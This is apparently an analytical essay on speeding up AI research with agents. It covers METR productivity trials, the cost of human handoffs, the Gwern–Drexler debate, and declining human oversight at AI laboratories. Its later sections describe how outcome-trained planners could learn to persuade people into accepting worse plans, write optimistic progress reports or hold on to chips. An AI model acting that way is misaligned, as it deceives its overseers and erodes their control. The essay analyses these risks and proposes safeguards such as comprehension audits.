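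METR had found in its own research that developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a trial with AI tools from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers thought AI made them faster, but tasks took them 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The tools have changed so much since then that the result is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, but it is still a good reason to doubt self-reports.

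In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took 18 per cent less time for the returning developers and 4 per cent less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. In February METR (2026) called the data an unreliable signal and decided to redesign the study.

The main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed held back some tasks in case METR made them do those by hand. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Suppose, for example, that a developer has one such task and nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up. Together they take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a speedup of 1.9. If the developer leaves the 20-hour task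 out of the trial, the measured speedup is 1.

Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably kept more people away. Some participants didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, so nobody could tell exactly how long each task took. METR thinks the true speedup was probably higher than its estimate, but can't tell by how much.

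One way around the refusals is to study work people have already done. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of sessions in which METR's technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The aim, according to METR's *Notes*, was to find out whether transcripts could be an alternative way to estimate productivity gains. Nobody has to give up AI for such a study, because the transcript records what the agent did and an analyst can estimate how long the same job would have taken by hand. The result depends on how accurate that estimate is. It is also only an upper limit on the productivity gain, because the hours saved include jobs that people would otherwise have skipped.

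Counting output has a similar weakness. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its eightfold increase in code per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. After allowing for such problems, Kwa inferred from that increase a researcher speedup of about 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026. Participants in METR's tabletop exercise estimated three to five for AI systems much stronger than those of early 2026. The agreement between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Her figure could easily be 4 or lower under other assumptions, and the staff's comes from informal answers to a question that people have answered badly before. Anthropic's internal models did improve between the spring and October, so a rise from 2.5 is credible, but nobody has measured its size.

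### The missing comparison

All of these speedups come from people who could give agents tasks of any length, so none of them measures research restricted to short tasks. Long tasks may account for a good part of the gain. According to Anthropic, code output per engineer began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself, and climbed more steeply in 2026, when models began to work on their own for longer. The models were also getting better at short tasks over this period, so Anthropic's chart doesn't show how much of the increase came from longer tasks.

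The example project gives an idea of how much a restriction might slow research. With one-hour subtasks, people work for 6.25 hours in each round. Even with instant agents, the researcher speedup could therefore be at most 16/6.25, or about 2.6, and overall progress would be about 1.45 times as fast. A laboratory working this way could not double its pace through AI labour alone unless people became quicker at handoffs or needed fewer of them.

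These limits rest on an invented 15-minute handoff, and none of the measurements at Anthropic or in METR's trials can replace it. The research notes that METR lists don't include an experiment that limits agents to short tasks. Such an experiment would need two groups of researchers with the same AI model, chips and problem, such as reducing the computing power that a small language model needs without making it worse on long documents. In one group, an agent could work for as long as the researchers liked. In the other, software would stop each run after an amount of work that takes a person about an hour, and a researcher would have to review the result and write a new specification before the next run. The organisers would need to convert that hour into a limit on the agent's running time, which they could do by timing people and agents on practice tasks.

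People would orchestrate the work in both groups, so a difference in speed would come from handoffs, spoiled work and lost context. Another group could keep the one-hour limit but have an AI system specify and review the subtasks. Comparing the two short-task groups would show how much of the delay comes from human attention and how much from splitting the work.

METR's difficulties suggest several precautions. The organisers should choose the problems, so that participants can't hold back those that suit long runs. Each team should solve one problem under each condition, in random order, and receive full payment only after finishing both. The main measure should be the elapsed time until a team reaches a target score on a hidden test, since people who run several agents can't reliably report their hours. Software could separately record how long people spend on specifications and reviews,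 how long agents work, and how long everyone waits for experiments. The experiments would have to last hours, as they do in real projects. If they took only minutes, handoffs would fill most of the day and the restriction would seem to slow research more than it does.

The trial would have to be fairly large. In the example project, a round takes 12.55 hours when an agent does all the coding and analysis in one run, and 15.55 hours, or 24 per cent longer, when the work is split into one-hour subtasks. If the times that comparable teams need often differ by a factor of about 1.65, a trial that assigned each team to one condition would need roughly 85 teams per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Fewer teams would be needed if each worked under both conditions, because lasting differences between teams would not affect the comparison.

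Even this experiment would test only half of the scheme, because it limits how people use an agent but not how its developer trains it. The developer may already have trained the agent on long projects, and some of what it learned there could make it better at short tasks. To measure how much short-horizon training slows research, a company would have to train two versions of one model, rewarding one of them only for work within short tasks, and give both to research teams. Only a company with a strong model and a lot of spare computing power could do that.

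Companies could learn something more easily from their own records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company could also record how long each agent works between human checks and how much attention each check takes. Those records would provide real values for the time and attention that handoffs take, but they would not give a fair comparison between short and long tasks, because people tend to choose long runs for jobs they already trust an agent to finish.

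## The pressure to hand planning to a system trained on long projects

A laboratory that keeps its agents to short tasks has to compete with laboratories that don't. Four premises lead from there to the conclusion that it will eventually give up the scheme:

1. Once agents do the coding and analysis, human orchestration takes up much of the remaining time.
2. An AI system could orchestrate much faster than people, and well enough.
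3. Training on long projects produces the best orchestrator.
4. Competition rewards laboratories that make the change.

If all four are true, developers will end up building the kind of system that they split up research to avoid.

The example project supports the premise about human time, more strongly when the subtasks are short. With one-hour subtasks, people spend 6.25 of the round's 15.55 hours on orchestration, or 40 per cent. If an agent does all the coding and analysis in one run, people spend 3.25 of 12.55 hours, or 26 per cent. So the limit on task length, imposed for safety, creates much of the pressure to take people out of orchestration. The players in METR's tabletop exercise had no such limit and still ran short of attention. Kwa observed that when agents can carry out ideas almost as fast as a person can type them, it makes sense to try the best three at once, and keeping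 the work organised becomes the hard part.

### Gwern's argument and Drexler's reply

The writer Gwern made an early version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), responding to proposals for "tool AI". Such systems only provide information, as Google Maps does with routes, and leave every action to people. Gwern applied Amdahl's law to human overseers. If an overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, speeding up the software can never make the program more than twice as fast. The faster the software gets, the more a firm gains by removing the overseer, even if the replacement is worse in other respects.

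Gwern illustrates how this ends with advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters contributed a lot by choosing among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

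Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose not to act, so it can do anything a tool can do and more. It can also choose what to learn from. Choosing each test based on earlier results often takes far fewer tests than following a fixed plan, and research is a long series of such choices.

The first half of that argument shows only that some agent could match any tool. Training might not find that agent, and Gwern notes that the agent would need enough data to learn when not to act. Gwern's division between tools and agents also differs from the one that matters here. Agents in decomposed research already act, since they edit files and run programs, but they aren't rewarded for how the project turns out. The trading example is a reason to replace the person, but not a reason to prefer a replacement trained on long projects.

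Drexler replied to this kind of argument in 2019 by treating planning as a bounded service. In an AI system for engineering design, for example, one component could discuss the client's wishes, another could turn them into specifications, and a third could generate designs and test them in simulation. Each component finishes its job, and none is assigned to steer the world towards some goal. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes a process in which several AI models compete to propose plans, people choose among them with advice from AI critics, and other systems carry out the chosen plan as tasks with fixed budgets.

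Drexler accepts that competition will push people out of fast decisions such as guiding a missile or trading shares. But strategic plans guide action over long periods, so their quality matters more than how fast leaders choose them. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry can pick one almost at once. Drexler therefore sees little reason for leaders to give up strategic control.

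Delays for human thought matter less in planning an experiment than in trading shares, but more than in setting national strategy. Whether two hours of thought is a serious delay depends on how long the rest of the work takes.

### What each stage of the handover saves

A laboratory can hand over orchestration in stages. Suppose an AI system does each part of it ten times as fast as people. If the system only specifies and reviews the one-hour subtasks, the 3.25 hours of handoffs shrink to about 20 minutes. If it also plans the experiments and judges the results, the 3 hours people spend on that work shrink to 18 minutes. In Drexler's arrangement, which lies between these two, the system drafts the plans and verdicts, and a person spends 15 minutes choosing a plan and another 15 confirming a verdict.

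| Who orchestrates | Length of a round (hours) | Speedup | Speedup if experiments take 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 15.55 | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| AI specifies and reviews subtasks | 12.63 | 1.90 | 3.62 |
| AI also drafts plans and verdicts, people choose | 10.43 | 2.30 | 5.42 |
| AI does everything | 9.93 | 2.42 | 6.11 |

About half of the total saving, 2.9 of 5.6 hours, comes from having the system specify and review subtasks, so the laboratory can get that half without handing over the direction of the research. Letting people choose from a list saves about four fifths of the rest. Removing people altogether saves only another half an hour per round, which makes the project 5 per cent faster.

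With an 8-hour experiment in every round, the speedup can't exceed 3 even if everything else is instant. Shorter experiments raise that ceiling, but they also make human planning a larger share of each round. Handing over planning and judging makes the project 27 per cent faster when experiments take 8 hours and 69 per cent faster when they take 2. With 2-hour experiments, even the half-hour a person spends choosing from a list adds 13 per cent to the project's length. Smaller trials and early stopping speed up decomposed research, but they also strengthen the case for abandoning it.

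These figures assume that a person is available at any hour. A researcher who works eight hours a day, five days a week, would complete about one 12.63-hour round per working day, because each result arrives in the evening and waits until morning. An AI planner that works around the clock would complete 17 rounds a week instead of five. A list of options doesn't avoid the overnight delay, since it also has to wait for the researcher.

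The laboratory could have people work in shifts. Researchers could also approve conditional plans before they go home, such as "if the variant loses less than 1 per cent on long documents, test it on the larger model; otherwise check the code". Drexler similarly says that strategies in general can include swift responses that people approved long before. But a conditional plan covers only the results somebody thought of, and a few surprises would bring the project back to one round a day.

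In a year, a laboratory whose projects run 27 per cent faster than its rival's does work that would take the rival more than 15 months. The gap grows if faster orchestration can partly make up for scarce chips. By Greenblatt's formula, AI review would raise the pace of overall progress from 1.34 to 1.65 times the original, and AI planning to 2.47 times. Kwa expects some organisations to face enormous competitive pressure to streamline review and shorten experiments. However, competition rewards results, and a fast planner could still choose the wrong experiments.

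### Whether an AI system would plan well enough

If people do the planning and AI does the rest, 20 rounds of the example project take about 252 hours. An AI planner that needed 25 rounds to get equally far would still finish slightly sooner, though it would use a quarter more chip time. At 26 rounds it would be slower. With 2-hour experiments, it could take up to 33 rounds and still finish sooner. This fits Gwern's prediction that a worse but faster replacement can be worthwhile.

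Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, including the planning of research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the successors of both, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any of the tasks.

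In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These weaknesses matter for orchestration. In the sparse attention project, a planner with them might settle on its first explanation for the poor results on long documents and keep testing new variants, even though the real cause was a script that cut off the ends of the documents. More rounds wouldn't help until somebody questioned the explanation.

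Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research judgement points the other way, since human experts needed 2.3 times as much chip time as the best model. If an AI planner reduced the number of rounds by that factor, the example project would need about nine rounds instead of twenty, and its speedup would be 5.4, well above the ceiling of 3 that assumes a fixed number of rounds. People would then be tempted to hand over planning mostly because the AI made better choices, and much less because it made them faster.

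The difference between the two findings probably comes from how the work was scored. Jaffe and Sherburn's problems had a quick and reliable score, and the models' advantage shrank when the models couldn't see the scoring rule. Epoch AI's staff graded open-ended work by hand. Laboratories will therefore probably start by giving AI systems the planning of work that can be scored quickly and reliably. For example, an AI system may already be better than human researchers at choosing which attention variant to test next, but worse at judging whether attention is still worth working on.

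### Whether the planner needs long-horizon training

The arithmetic so far gives a laboratory a reason to use an AI planner, but not to train it on long projects. The laboratory could give a model with only short-horizon training the project's goal and all its results, and ask it for the next experiment. That model would take the same 18 minutes per round as a planner trained on whole projects. Long-horizon training helps only if it leads to better choices. If it reduced the number of rounds from twenty to sixteen, the project would be 25 per cent faster.

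There is a good argument that the choices would be better. A planner trained on outcomes can discover strategies that nobody taught it, whereas Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their short-sighted method can't teach an agent strategies its overseer doesn't recognise. Developers already train orchestrators on outcomes at a smaller scale. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, used reinforcement learning to teach its model Kimi K2.5 to divide a task among several copies of an agent and combine their results. Moonshot kept the subordinate agents fixed during this training, so only the orchestrator learned from success or failure.

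This is a mild form of long-horizon training, because the reward depends on a whole task that many agents carried out. But a task such as a large web search is far shorter than a research project, and its result is much easier to score. Reports from users are even less informative about training. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra and found that the model could direct other agents and evaluate their work. This is evidence that a current model can orchestrate, but we can't infer from it which part of the training made this possible.

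Training on whole research projects would also be slow. With an AI planner, one attempt at the twenty-round example project takes 199 hours, 160 of them for experiments, and produces only one score. In the same time, an agent could make about 2,000 attempts at a six-minute subtask, each with its own reward. A developer could use smaller or simulated projects instead, but the planner would then learn what works in those. Gwern admits that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. But a planner built from a language model doesn't start from scratch, so it may need many fewer attempts.

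Drexler suggests a way to reward good plans without rewarding a planner for getting its way. Suppose people accept a plan with probability $P$, the plan is worth $V$ if they carry it out, and the project is worth $V_0$ if they reject it. A planner that earns its reward from the project's final result learns to maximise

$$P\,V + (1-P)\,V_0$$

A system rewarded for a project's expected value can increase its reward by improving its plan or by making people more likely to accept it. Suppose the project is worth 4 without the plan. An honestly presented plan worth 10 that people accept half the time scores 7 on average. A more persuasively presented plan worth only 8 that they accept 95 per cent of the time scores 7.8, so training would favour the worse plan. If the reward is instead the expected value of the plan, given that people accept it, the plans score 10 and 8, and persuasion brings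 no advantage.

$V$ is hard to estimate. If the laboratory asks an overseer for an estimate, the training can stay short-horizon, but the estimate is only as good as the overseer. If the laboratory carries out the accepted plans and measures how well they work, the planner is learning from long-run outcomes again. Drexler also warns that if developers compete for users, the systems with the most appealing advice may win. Even without reinforcement learning, a laboratory could get a weaker version of the same problem by trying ten planners and keeping the one whose projects seemed to go best.

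### How far laboratories have gone

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on the share of its AI research that AI performs, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about a quarter of the work in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) explains that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

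*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the share led by Claude was below 1 per cent in February. By August, AI was at least a collaborator in over 90 per cent of the work, but fully autonomous in none of it. Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks collected from work records, chat messages and documents from July, which it sorted into 542 categories at several levels. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. A model may misjudge its own independence, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise if the company graded both months in the same way.

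A task that Claude leads already falls outside the strict scheme, because a person makes one broad request and doesn't specify the pieces. People still decide what to request, so the figure doesn't show that Claude sets the direction of the research. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads, which seems unlikely if companies automate the easiest tasks first.

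Bodkin and colleagues write that frontier laboratories are moving away from human code review. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and another OpenAI researcher, who says that staff now have to ask a second copy of the model to read what the first one wrote. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing. We can't tell from these individual remarks how common the experience is.

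Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described AI adoption as a series of steps. In July 2026 he placed Anthropic on the third, where automatic checks do most of the reviewing and people step in only for exceptions. He said the company was pushing towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents and hundreds or thousands of them run at once. An AI system would then do much of the orchestration.

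Bodkin and colleagues measured human review in open-source AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026, using between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter. The median regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code at the end than at the start. People other than the author still reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but that gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. The 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk, mostly through automation, had review rates below 30 per cent by one measure and about 40 per cent by another.

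Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line. The rate fell to 36 per cent of its 2024 level for changes that used AI, and to 46 per cent for other changes. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention. A simpler explanation also fits the numbers, which is that reviewers are as busy as before but have far more to read. If the amount of code rises by 183 per cent and the number of comments stays the same, comments per line fall to 35 per cent of their earlier level. Either way, each line gets less human attention, although open-source projects may differ from the private work of AI companies.

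People look at very little of what agents do at Anthropic when they search for dangerous behaviour. According to IT之家, software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for a closer look, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person. This monitoring is separate from checking the quality of the research, so the numbers don't measure how many research results people review.

### What people give up at each stage

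When an AI system takes over specification and review, the laboratory loses an independent check on each piece of work. If the reviewer and the agent are copies of one model, they are likely to overlook the same mistakes, and Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. At this stage, people still choose every experiment, and the agents' rewards depend only on short tasks.

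People who hand over work also lose knowledge they would need to take it back. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned to use a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster. Chan and colleagues add that automated research might produce results people find hard to follow, for example because they rely on new mathematics. They also point out that companies may use the time they save to advance AI capabilities, which creates more work to oversee.

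Handing over the planning removes the point at which somebody could notice a project drifting. Each subtask may pass its review while the sequence leads to a result nobody chose. Drexler argues that a system built from many parts is easier to correct than a single agent. Its planning models take goals as prompts and produce written plans, which Drexler expects people to be able to read. A commenter on Drexler's post *The Open Agency Model* objected that a system can go wrong even if all its parts are sound, as a corporation of good people can. The commenter added that corporations and governments are often very hard to divert from their goals.

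Written plans only help if someone studies them. Tom Cunningham, who took part in METR's exercise, compared working with very capable agents to running a research laboratory. Laboratory heads often have no time to follow detailed arguments, so their students have less reason to check the details, and the laboratory can end up publishing superficial papers. He worries less about this with agents, because checking their work takes little effort. That is reassuring about routine errors, but less so if another AI system does the checking.

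Until a laboratory trains the planner on whole projects, no agent has been rewarded for steering a project over weeks, which is a safeguard even when nobody is paying attention. Training on whole projects removes that safeguard because it strengthens whatever raised the final score, including optimistic progress reports or a habit of holding on to chips. A laboratory that regrets handing over review can give it back to people, as long as enough of them still have the skill. Removing a tendency from a trained model is harder, and the laboratory might have to return to an earlier version and lose the improvements made since. This last stage therefore has the least certain gain and the loss that is hardest to reverse.

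### What could slow the handover

A laboratory can remove some of the delay and still have a person read everything. In the example project, a person could review the ten coding subtasks during the 8-hour experiment that uses the code, and stop the experiment if anything is wrong. If 10 of the 15 minutes per handoff go to review, this shortens the round by 100 minutes and raises the speedup from 1.54 to 1.73. An AI reviewer would save less than twice as much time. This approach works only if automatic tests catch the faults that would hold up the next subtask, and if the laboratory can accept wasting a little chip time when the person finds a fault late.

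Bodkin and colleagues propose a rule that would penalize companies for no longer understanding their own research. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a finished experiment or a change to a training method. The people responsible have to explain it in a meeting of about 90 minutes without using AI to answer. At least one of them must be able to explain each important aspect of the design, the code and the decisions, though they needn't know why the trained model behaves as it does. If none of them can explain one of these aspects, the company has to pause the release of any system that depends on that work until one of them can.

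A modest number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, the chance that 17 randomly chosen projects all pass is $0.75^{17}$, or less than 1 per cent. If only one in twenty would fail, it takes 90 audits to be that sure of finding a failure. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take about three months, 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. The company's researchers would need more time than that to understand their work in the first place. Nobody has tried such audits at an AI company yet, so we don't know whether auditors can tell real understanding from good preparation.

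Companies could also require human approval for particular decisions. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track where AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and keep lists of what AI systems are permitted to do. With such records, a company could let an AI system specify and review subtasks but require a person to approve each change of direction. Outsiders with access to the records could then see whether the company was changing which decisions required approval.

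Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor its figures on automation. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company's promise includes testing whether staff understand the research. Access doesn't guarantee that the public will learn what the evaluators find. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that the company had redacted evidence, but not to publish that evidence.

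A company that adopts any of these measures alone still loses speed. Bodkin and colleagues expect competition to tempt companies to weaken voluntary audits, and consider binding rules for all competitors the strongest protection. They also cite proposals to limit the computing power companies may use for capabilities research, and to require a delay before a company can use a new model for AI research. If every laboratory had to keep people in charge of planning, each would still lose the 27 per cent, but none would fall behind the others because of it.
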